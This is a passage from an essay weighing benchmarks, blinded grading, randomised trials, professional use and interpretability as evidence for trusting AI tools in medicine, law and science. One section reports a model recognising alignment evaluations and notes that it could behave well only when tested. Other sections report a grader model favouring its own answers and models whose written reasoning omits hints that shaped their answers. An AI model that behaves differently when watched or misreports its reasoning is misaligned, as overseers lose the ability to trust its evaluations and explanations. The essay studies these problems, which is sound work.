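| Benchmark | How often a system is right on fixed tasks | The tasks may differ from real work, or the system may have seen them before |
| Blinded expert grading | Which answers experts rate highly when they don't know the source | The experts may miss the same errors as users |
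| Randomised trial | What difference the tool makes to people's work or to patients | It is slow, and covers one version in one setting |

These methods can give results that conflict with each other and with professionals' choices. This happened publicly in the summer of 2026 with the tool that more US doctors use than any other.

### The dispute over OpenEvidence

In June 2026, Vishwanath and colleagues at the hospital system NYU Langone Health published *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* in Nature Medicine. They compared two tools made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) describes the three tests. One used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which draws on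 medical licensing exams. Another used 500 items from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released with its own scoring rules. The third used 100 questions that NYU physicians had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT. The general models beat both clinical tools on all three tests.

The third test is the most informative, because its questions weren't public and so couldn't have been in any model's training data. Twelve US physicians graded the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. According to the *Peer Review File* (2026) that the journal published with the study, the general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. The AI summaries in Google's search results averaged 3.27. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

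The gap was partly due to OpenEvidence's writing, which scored only 2.84 for clarity. If the overall score is a plain average of the four grades, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three. No system produced significantly more harmful or invented content than the others.

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. Its best objection was that the general models might have seen the MedQA and HealthBench questions and answers during training, a problem known as contamination. The journal's reviewers had raised this too. OpenEvidence also objected that HealthBench rewards style, and Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, quotes the company's example of an answer that scored 20% worse for lacking a particular email header. The NYU group had used the three general models themselves to grade the HealthBench answers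 by majority vote, which one reviewer still considered somewhat circular.

These objections don't apply to the test that used NYU's own questions. OpenEvidence pointed out that the group added this test only after the reviewers complained, but that doesn't make the test any worse. Its better objection was that the group hadn't explained how it chose the 100 questions. OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the NYU researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that the paper appeared after the company refused. The group had submitted the paper in December 2025, and Oermann, its senior author, said they had disclosed their interests as the journal requires.

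OpenEvidence has been less wary of exam questions when it did well on them. Kucharski recalls that the company announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam in 2025. In September 2026, three months after it attacked the use of MedQA, its new Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA, according to Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Saab and colleagues had clinicians recheck the MedQA questions and judged 7.4% unfit for testing, because they lacked key information, had a wrong official answer or allowed several answers. Unless somebody has corrected the answer key, a system can get a perfect score only by matching the key's mistakes.

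### The rival evaluation

Three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison, and they had results less than two weeks later. The resulting paper, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June. In 1,156 comparisons, 149 physicians saw two answers side by side, without the systems' names, to a question from their own specialty and chose the better one on five criteria.

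The main measure was the win difference:

$$\text{win difference} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 24.7 percentage points, compared with about −2 for Claude and Gemini and −21 for GPT-5.5. It also came first on usefulness, sources, completeness and ease of checking. When the researchers counted only answers that physicians called "much better", its lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points. In direct comparisons with Claude, physicians considered OpenEvidence more accurate 38% of the time and otherwise saw no difference or preferred Claude.

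OpenEvidence helped to plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. No author is affiliated with the company, and Feng analyzed the data without knowing which system was which. This protects the analysis from bias, but it can't correct for who replied. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. About half already had OpenEvidence accounts. These physicians gave OpenEvidence a win difference of 34 points for accuracy, compared with 23 from those without accounts, so familiarity may explain part of its lead but is unlikely to explain all of it.

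Both results could be right, because each group took its questions from the users of a different kind of tool. Oermann told Palmer that NYU physicians tended to ask GPT short questions, while the questions in Feng's study were far longer. Physicians presumably learn which questions suit the tool they use, and may take other questions elsewhere. The physician Adam Rodman told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. If many doctors do this, each tool will have an advantage on questions taken from its own users.

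Blinded grading removes several influences that make professional use hard to interpret, such as a tool being free, built into records software or popular with colleagues. But graders still have to notice errors. Feng's physicians typically spent about two minutes on each comparison, with no answer key, and could miss a wrong dose in a well-written answer as easily as a doctor on a ward could. They also agreed with each other only modestly, with agreement between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the criteria and 0.09 on ease of checking, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

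### Physicians' choices and the benchmark scores

OpenEvidence based its argument from preference on the NOHARM study, which also scored the tools' answers and so allows a direct check on whether physicians chose the most accurate tool. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) based the study, *First, do NOHARM*, on real cases in which a doctor had asked a Stanford specialist for written advice. For 100 cases, they listed 4,249 things that a doctor might do, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each from 1 to 9 according to how far its benefits outweighed its harms. An answer could go wrong by recommending something harmful or by leaving out something the patient needed.

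The main score combines precision $P$, the share of a system's recommendations that were appropriate, with recall $R$, the share of appropriate actions that it recommended:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Errors that could do more harm count for more in both precision and recall. A system that recommends only one safe test has high precision but low recall, so it can't score well by being cautious.

The evaluation included four clinical tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, AMBOSS and Glass Health. According to Palmer, between 2.9% and 5.4% of their answers contained a potentially severe error, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four clinical tools. Across 100 basic cases, the gap between 2.9% and 5.4% is two or three cases.

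The companies publicised the rankings anyway. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) puts its own tool first, with an $F_1$ of 86.15%. Doximity announced that it had outranked OpenEvidence. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, disputed Doximity's score and complained that a rigorous study wouldn't let AI systems ask for "re-tests".

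The data on which tools physicians chose come from a separate experiment within NOHARM. Each of the 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Physicians chose OpenEvidence in 45 of the 202 free-choice responses (22.3%) and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or similar chatbots in 40 (19.8%). The finding that they chose OpenEvidence over all other AI chatbots combined is therefore based on a difference of five responses, which could easily be chance.

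Palmer reports that nobody in the experiment chose Doximity's tool, although the benchmark found no significant difference between it and OpenEvidence. The split of 45 responses to none is therefore evidence of the two companies' reach among doctors, but not of any difference in accuracy that the benchmark could detect. The NOHARM results give no reason to think that the physicians' favourite was the most accurate clinical tool, or that it was clearly worse than the others. They do suggest that a doctor who picked any of the four over a general chatbot chose well, while the NYU study suggests the opposite.

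NOHARM also shows why doctors' satisfaction could be misleading. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and an answer that leaves out an urgent test looks complete unless the doctor already knows the test is needed. The scoring may exaggerate these errors, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when an answer only implied it, and because doctors may not expect a chatbot to remind them to book a follow-up visit.

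### Legal research tools

Lawyers were already buying AI research tools from the two best-known legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, when Magesh and colleagues tested the tools in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. The researchers put 202 legal questions to Lexis+ AI and to Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, with GPT-4 for comparison. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

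| Tool | Accurate answers | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 43% |

The remaining answers were incomplete or were refusals. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17% of questions, but it did not fully answer most of the questions it was asked.

The tools seldom invented a case, since they search a database of real ones. More often they misread a real case or missed that a later decision had overruled it. For example, Lexis+ AI presented the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled that decision in 2022. A lawyer who clicked on the link would have found a real decision and might have been reassured.

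Magesh and colleagues deliberately included difficult questions, some with false premises, so lawyers probably got wrong answers to fewer than a third of their everyday questions. They also ran the tests in 2024, and the models behind these products have improved greatly since. But lawyers were using the products at the time, and a buyer could not have learned from the vendors' sales that one product hallucinated about twice as often as another.

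Newer tests are more favourable to AI. For the *Vals Legal AI Report* on legal research (2025), Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested ChatGPT, three legal research tools and lawyers working without AI on about 200 questions. The AI systems scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the legal tools, which did better mainly on the quality of their citations. The test did not include the products from Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, which are the ones most lawyers know.

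*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 127 law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI (a legal research tool), OpenAI's o1-preview or no AI. Both systems generally improved the quality of the students' work and made them more productive. Students using o1-preview submitted some invented material, while those using Vincent AI submitted about as little as those without AI. Someone who judged the tools only by the students' enthusiasm might well have missed this difference, because both made the work faster.

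### AlphaFold and blind prediction

The best example of well-founded reliance in science is probably AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. More than three million researchers have used it. Biologists had strong evidence that it worked before most of them tried it, because DeepMind had entered it in a contest that was almost impossible to cheat in.

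The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest that has taken place every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just worked out, or soon will, but haven't published. Teams receive only the sequences and submit their predictions by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured shapes. Because the answers aren't public when the teams submit, no system can have memorised them. The organisers choose the proteins, so teams can't pick ones that suit their methods.

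*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone at the 2020 contest was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

AlphaFold also gives each part of a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well that part would match the real structure on a standard measure of accuracy. Jumper and colleagues checked these scores on 10,795 protein chains whose structures were newer than the training data, and the best straight-line fit was

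$$\text{actual accuracy} = 0.997 \times \text{predicted accuracy} - 1.17$$

A predicted score of 90 corresponded to an actual score of about 89 on average, although individual proteins varied a good deal. A biologist can rely on the parts with high scores and ignore the rest, whereas many chatbot users have to guess which confident sentences to check.

The scores have limits. Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2024). They found that about 10% of the highest-confidence predictions had errors large enough to make them unsuitable for detailed work such as drug design. In *AlphaFold2 fails to predict protein fold switching* (2022), Chakravarty and Porter examined predictions for proteins that switch between two shapes, and found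 that 94% of them captured only one of the shapes. Pak and colleagues tested AlphaFold on another task in *Using AlphaFold to predict the impact of single mutations on protein stability and function* (2023), and found little or no relationship between the changes in its output and the measured effects of the mutations.

CASP results support relying on AlphaFold to predict one stable shape, which is the task in the contest. Having three million users doesn't show that AlphaFold is also reliable for mutations, just as doctors' use of a tool for notes doesn't show that it gets doses right. But these users' experience is better evidence than most professional use, because many of them can check the predictions independently. Crystallographers, for example, use AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point for interpreting X-ray data, and a badly wrong prediction usually won't fit the data.

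### Trials that follow patients

A benchmark can show that a system's answers are good, but patients benefit only if someone acts on them. MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, tested a full screening procedure in which radiologists used AI. In 2021 and 2022, it randomly assigned women to either standard screening with two readers or screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, with suspicious areas marked.

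Radiologists had found more cancers with AI than without it in earlier results, but some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly to ever cause harm, so finding them would not have helped those women. The researchers therefore waited to see how many women developed cancer in the two years or so after a clear mammogram. These interval cancers tend to be more dangerous, and a screening method that catches more of the dangerous cancers should leave fewer interval cancers.

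In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study* in the Lancet.

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

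The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore doesn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers, but it rules out an increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

A radiologist could have noticed the lighter workload within a week, but the difference in interval cancers is only 0.21 per 1,000 women. That is about one case a year for a radiologist who screens 5,000 women, and that woman might be diagnosed at another hospital. Radiologists' enthusiasm for the system would therefore reflect the time it saves, as their use of older mammography software partly reflected what Medicare paid. Only the trial could show that the system saved time without harming patients.

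The trial covered one AI system in one country with an organised screening programme. Its results came out in 2026, from women screened in 2021 and 2022. Jonathan Chen, who co-wrote NOHARM, told Palmer that AI changes faster than such trials can finish. A hospital that buys today's version of the software has to assume that it is at least as good as the version in the trial.

Chatbots have fewer trials of this kind. Several researchers pointed Palmer to work by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI system that warned them of possible mistakes, across 39,849 patient visits. Clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by other physicians who reviewed the records. Their patients were slightly less likely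 to report that they weren't feeling better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### How benchmarks go wrong

Contamination can inflate a score in a way that is easy to calculate if we know how much of the test a model has memorised. Suppose it knows the answers to a share $c$ of the questions and would be right on a share $a$ of new ones. Its score is

$$s = c + (1-c)\,a \quad \text{so} \quad a = \frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

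A model that scores 90% after memorising half of the test would get only 80% of new questions right. Outsiders rarely know how much of a test a model has memorised, since companies don't publish their training data.

One solution is to keep part of the test secret. Wu and colleagues released about 30% of their cases and held back the rest. To find out what cheating would look like, they gave one model the released cases with their answers and trained another on them. Both did almost perfectly on the released cases and much worse on the secret ones. None of the systems they were evaluating showed this pattern. CASP's solution is even better, because its organisers need new proteins for every contest, but it works only in fields where observation or experiment keeps producing new answers.

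Even an uncontaminated benchmark can test the wrong thing. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten systems on both standardised clinical scenarios and scenarios from real practice. OpenEvidence came seventh on the standardised scenarios and first on the real ones. Two general models, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, came second and third on the standardised scenarios but seventh and ninth on the real ones. A hospital that chose by the standardised results would have rejected the system that did best on real cases. These results give some support to the physicians who preferred OpenEvidence before the paper was published, although it scored only 0.447 out of 1 on the real scenarios.

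The choice of grader is another problem. Companies and researchers often use AI models as graders because experts are expensive. Feng and colleagues had three general models repeat the physicians' comparisons. The models' rankings mostly matched the physicians' on which system was best, but not on the order of the rest. GPT-5.5, which the physicians ranked last, markedly favored its own answers.

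In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a large gap between benchmark scores and performance at work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra score roughly the same on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch then gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. No model fully met the standard on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. These weaknesses matter a great deal in a report but hardly at all in a test with one right answer per question.

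Epoch's staff graded a limited set of tasks from one small organisation, so a law firm might find a different gap or none. But someone at Epoch who had used both models for a month would probably have noticed a difference that the index didn't show.

Models may also behave differently in tests because they recognise them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations look for misconduct such as deception or sabotage. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested could pass every evaluation and still misbehave in real use. This is less of a concern for medical or legal questions, where a model has no obvious reason to answer better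 in a test than in practice. For conduct, though, a record of real use could be stronger evidence than a good test result, if somebody monitors what the model does.

### What use can reveal that tests miss

Professional use has its clearest advantage over benchmarks in detecting rare errors. If a medical tool makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 100,000 questions, a benchmark with 1,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including one that triggers it. Physicians ask OpenEvidence more than a million questions a day, according to Feng and colleagues, so at that rate the mistake would occur about ten times a day. If users noticed one in ten of these mistakes and reported 14% of those, the company would receive about one report a week. No affordable benchmark could do as well, but the company would learn nothing if users never recognised the mistake.

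Professional use also shows what people do with good advice. In the NOHARM experiment, physicians with GPT-5.4 did better than physicians without AI but worse than many AI systems did alone, because they often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Kucharski describes an analysis of almost 1,500 patient visits in Kenyan clinics where 99% of an AI system's recommendations fitted local guidelines. A benchmark would have given that system an excellent score without showing how clinicians responded to it. They ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for editing their notes, and when they did act on its suggestions, they were more likely to adopt harmful ones than beneficial ones.

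Professionals also run small tests themselves. According to Palmer, OpenEvidence has observed that new users tend to start with questions they can already answer and move on to others once they trust the tool. This is a sensible start, and contamination is less of a worry because the doctors make up the questions. But the questions doctors can already answer are mostly common ones, on which AI systems are also likely to do well. Suppose a tool is right 98% of the time on questions its users can answer and 85% of the time on those they can't. A doctor who tries 20 familiar questions has a 67% chance of seeing no mistakes, and may then rely on the tool for questions where it is wrong about one time in seven.

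Companies decide who may test their tools, so some tools can be judged only by use, where doctors can notice errors without the company's permission. UpToDate's AI tool isn't in NOHARM, and Nadler told Palmer that OpenEvidence would give researchers access case by case, but not for multiple-choice benchmarks. Companies that expect a good result are more likely to agree to testing, so published tests may make the tools as a group look better than they are.

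Both sides in the OpenEvidence dispute tested the systems on real questions from doctors, which is a good way to combine use with testing. Each side drew its questions from a single tool and had physicians read and grade the answers. A fairer comparison would take questions from the users of several tools, have specialists work out the answers before seeing any system's output, and include enough questions about treatment, which doctors ask about most. It would cost more than either study, and someone would have to repeat it whenever the companies changed their models.

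## Professional use compared with knowledge of how a system works

Users and testers both judge a system by its outputs, but people can also judge it by how it produces them. This mechanistic evidence can give them reason to expect the system to work in conditions where nobody has tried it. For example, an engineer who knows why a bridge stands can calculate whether it will carry a heavier lorry. Mechanistic evidence can also reveal failures that haven't happened yet. The guidance software that destroyed the first Ariane 5 had a good record on the Ariane 4, and more successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem. But anyone who compared the largest number the software could store with the values the new rocket's flight path would produce could have predicted the failure.

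This kind of knowledge is hard to get about a neural network, and philosophers disagree about how much it matters.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s a US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a less accurate program that produced rules people could read, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

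The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients matched the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have taken away the care that lowered their risk.

An accuracy score would have hidden this fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. A common way to score a model is to take the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival) and average it over all patients. If a share $p$ of patients die and the model predicts $q$ for each of them, the expected score is

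$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

and lower is better. In the hospitals' records $p$ is 5%, so a model that predicts 5% scores 0.0475. A model that predicts 25%, which is the risk that matters when deciding whom to send home, scores 0.0875. The dangerous model gets the better score, and a larger test set from the same hospitals would only make that result more certain.

Years of use might not have revealed the fault either. If doctors had consulted the model but kept sending asthma patients to intensive care, those patients would have kept surviving, and the predictions would still have looked right.

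The researchers noticed the problem before any clinical trial, because they could read the rule and knew enough medicine to doubt it. They presumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, though they couldn't see it there. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they had no way to know what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have done well because of extra care. The project therefore used logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could fix that by changing one number.

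Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible model that people can still read. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature of a patient, and from a few pairs of features:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, and a contribution of 1 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. Doctors can view each contribution as a graph and redraw any they think are wrong. On a dataset of 14,199 patients, the model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so making the model readable reduced accuracy only a little, if at all.

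The new model also rated asthma patients as lower risk. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but say this needs investigation. The graphs show what the model has learned, but people need other evidence to learn why the pattern exists. A doctor who deletes a contribution without that evidence may make the model worse.

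In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana points out that the unrepaired model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. The fault therefore lay in the intended use. A test of the actual decision would have exposed it, but only by sending asthma patients home to see what happened. Reading the rule gave the researchers the same warning without putting anyone at risk.

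### A face classifier with a good score

The pneumonia models had learned a real pattern with a known medical explanation, but Wu and Zhang's classifier of "criminal" faces, which Durán uses to argue that accuracy isn't enough, may have learned nothing about crime.

Durán gives the network's accuracy as about 95%, but Wu and Zhang (2016) report that figure as an AUC of 0.954 in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. The network classified 89.5% of the photos correctly, still far above the 61% it would have scored by labelling everyone a non-criminal.

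The 730 photos of criminals came from police, but Wu and Zhang collected the other 1,126 from the internet, mostly from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agencies. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, point out that a network could use any consistent difference between the two sources to separate the groups. For example, people may look more relaxed in a photo for their employer's website, and Wu and Zhang's colleagues thought that the typical non-criminal faces did look somewhat more relaxed. Wu and Zhang also couldn't control for social class, and they speculate that the network would have done worse if they had.

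Wu and Zhang's checks don't rule out this explanation. Their test with random labels suggests that the network hadn't simply memorised the photos. But random labels also break any link between label and source, so a network that relied on the source would have failed in the same way. They also added visual noise to drown out traces of particular cameras. Accuracy fell to 77%, still well above 61%, but noise doesn't remove facial expressions.

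Bowyer and colleagues showed how easily a classifier can get a high score this way. They trained a simple one on police mugshots and on ordinary photos from another collection, and it correctly sorted 95.86% of the photos held back for testing. They then gave it 689 photos from a third collection, whose subjects probably had few if any convictions, and it labelled 63% of them criminal. This doesn't prove that Wu and Zhang's network used a similar shortcut, but a high score on photos from the same two sources as the training photos is no evidence against that possibility.

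Wu and Zhang examined how the two groups' faces differed. On average, the criminals' upper lips were 23% more curved and the inner corners of their eyes were 6% closer together. Wu and Zhang presented these as features that distinguish criminals, but the differences may only be between the two sets of photos. Partial knowledge of how a classifier works can therefore mislead people who have no sound theory to check it against. Bowyer and colleagues doubt that a sound theory linking faces to criminality is possible. A man's face doesn't change when he decides to commit a crime or when his state legalises something he already does.

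Professional use would have been a poor check on this classifier. Police who investigated the people it flagged would find some crimes among them, as they would in any group, and would seldom learn about crimes by the people it cleared. (Wu and Zhang oppose any practical use. They calculate that, with a crime rate of 0.36%, a man whom the classifier flags has only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal.)

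### Whether we need to know why something works

These cases don't show that people must always understand a system before they rely on it. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) associates the opposite view, that accuracy matters more than explainability, with the philosopher Alex John London and with Durán and Jongsma. They hold that people should judge AI models in medicine by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

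London argued in 2019 that medicine properly uses many treatments whose mechanism nobody knows, as long as trials support them. Doctors gave patients aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and nobody is yet sure how lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on plausible theories have also done harm. Researchers once had reason to think that large doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A would prevent lung cancer, but in a large trial the people who took them were more likely to develop lung cancer and to die than those who did not. Vertebroplasty also has an obvious mechanism, since cement ought to steady a broken bone.

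The Russo-Williamson thesis, from *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (Russo and Williamson 2007), seems to contradict this. It holds that a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and that some mechanism accounts for the correlation. "Correlated" here means that the two are still statistically related after we adjust for other factors that might explain the link. Even then the correlation may not be causal, because there may be a factor that nobody thought of.

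Jeremy Howick objected that doctors had accepted aspirin and general anaesthesia without knowing their mechanisms. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, replies that the thesis requires only that a mechanism exists, not that anyone knows its details. Enough good trials can establish that a mechanism exists if they find a large effect and rule out chance, bias and other explanations, although Williamson thinks trials alone rarely achieve this in practice. Read this way, the thesis is compatible with London's main examples.

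People still disagree about whether knowledge of mechanisms can outweigh a trial. Williamson discusses a 2001 randomised trial in which patients had shorter hospital stays if someone prayed for them at least four years after they had been in hospital. Someone who gave such an effect one chance in a million before the trial, and gives the trial a likelihood ratio of 20 in its favour, should still give the effect only one chance in 50,000. Knowledge of mechanisms affects the starting probability, and in this case it rightly outweighs the trial.

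Knowledge of how something works can also strengthen a case when trials are impossible. In 2002 the International Agency for Research on Cancer did not consider it established that aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, causes cancer. Some years later it did. There was little new evidence from observing patients, but researchers had learned much more about how the substance acts in the body.

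The thesis is about causes, which matters for AI. A model can predict deaths under the usual care from correlations alone, as the pneumonia model did. But a claim about what will happen if a hospital acts on those predictions is causal, and ignorance of the mechanism became dangerous for that kind of claim.

London asks for trials and Williamson asks for evidence of correlation and mechanism, so neither would accept a tool just because many doctors use it. Aspirin and anaesthesia give the argument from use some support, though. Williamson notes that doctors had arguably established that both worked before anyone tested them in systematic comparative studies. Use was good evidence in these cases because the effects were large, quick and easy to see. Patients know within hours whether a headache has gone, and a surgeon knows at once whether the patient is unconscious.

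Durán objects to relying on a system's workings for a different reason, arguing that it is circular to justify an output by the functions that produced it. Knowing that the face network responded to lips and eyes helps explain how it reached its output, but isn't a reason to believe that output.

Durán seems right that inspection alone can't confirm an output, but it can still give people a reason to reject one. The researchers who read the asthma rule could see that it was dangerous without assuming that it was correct. It also isn't circular to compare a system's workings with independent knowledge, as people do when they trust a microscope because of the laws of optics. Durán himself mentions in a footnote that defenders of explanations could use them to show that the face network ignored everything scientifically relevant.

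### Looking inside a language model

A large language model is much harder to interpret than a set of graphs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the parts of a network combine to produce its outputs. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* that making AI safe requires understanding how whole systems function, and that researchers should seek this understanding with strategies from the life sciences.

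*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) is one of the most detailed attempts to explain how a model in public use works. In it, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate part of Haiku's calculations using 30 million "features", many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as a city or a disease. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others. They then suppressed features in Haiku itself to check whether its answer changed as expected.

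One prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked what other symptom a doctor should ask about. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but Haiku's features for preeclampsia were active and contributed to the answer. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku suggested loss of appetite instead, which would fit a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts.

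We learn more from this than from the correct answer. A model that works from symptoms to a diagnosis and then to further symptoms is probably more likely to cope with an unfamiliar patient than one that has memorised the question. But the finding concerns one prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even in those the method captured only a small fraction of what goes on in the model. Anthropic added that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. At that pace, researchers could examine only a tiny fraction of the questions that doctors ask chatbots.

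A hospital therefore can't use results like these to estimate how often a chatbot gets doses wrong. Anthropic has also replaced Haiku 3.5 with newer models, and a finding about one version, like a record of its use, may not hold for the next.

### Explanations that users see

Asking a system to explain itself would be much easier, but its explanation may not match how it reached the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the sum while others work out its last digit. When they asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the units and carrying the one.

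In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but a doctor who finds a chatbot's reasoning sensible can't assume that reasoning produced the answer.

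Separate software that explains a model's predictions has similar problems. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that popular explanation methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. One such method is SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), think explanations are unavoidably somewhat unfaithful to the model, because a simpler model that matched the original completely could replace it. They recommend that experts verify outputs rather than rely on explanations. Oh is more favourable to these explanations, because even an imperfect one can suggest a hypothesis for scientists to test.

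Explanations can also make people rely on a tool more without making their answers more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong, but they did no better than when they saw the AI's confidence without an explanation.

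For example, suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and people who reject its answer are right only if the tool was wrong. Adding explanations leads people to accept 90% of the tool's right answers instead of 85%, and 70% of its wrong answers instead of 50%.

| | Answers accepted | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 78% | 78% |
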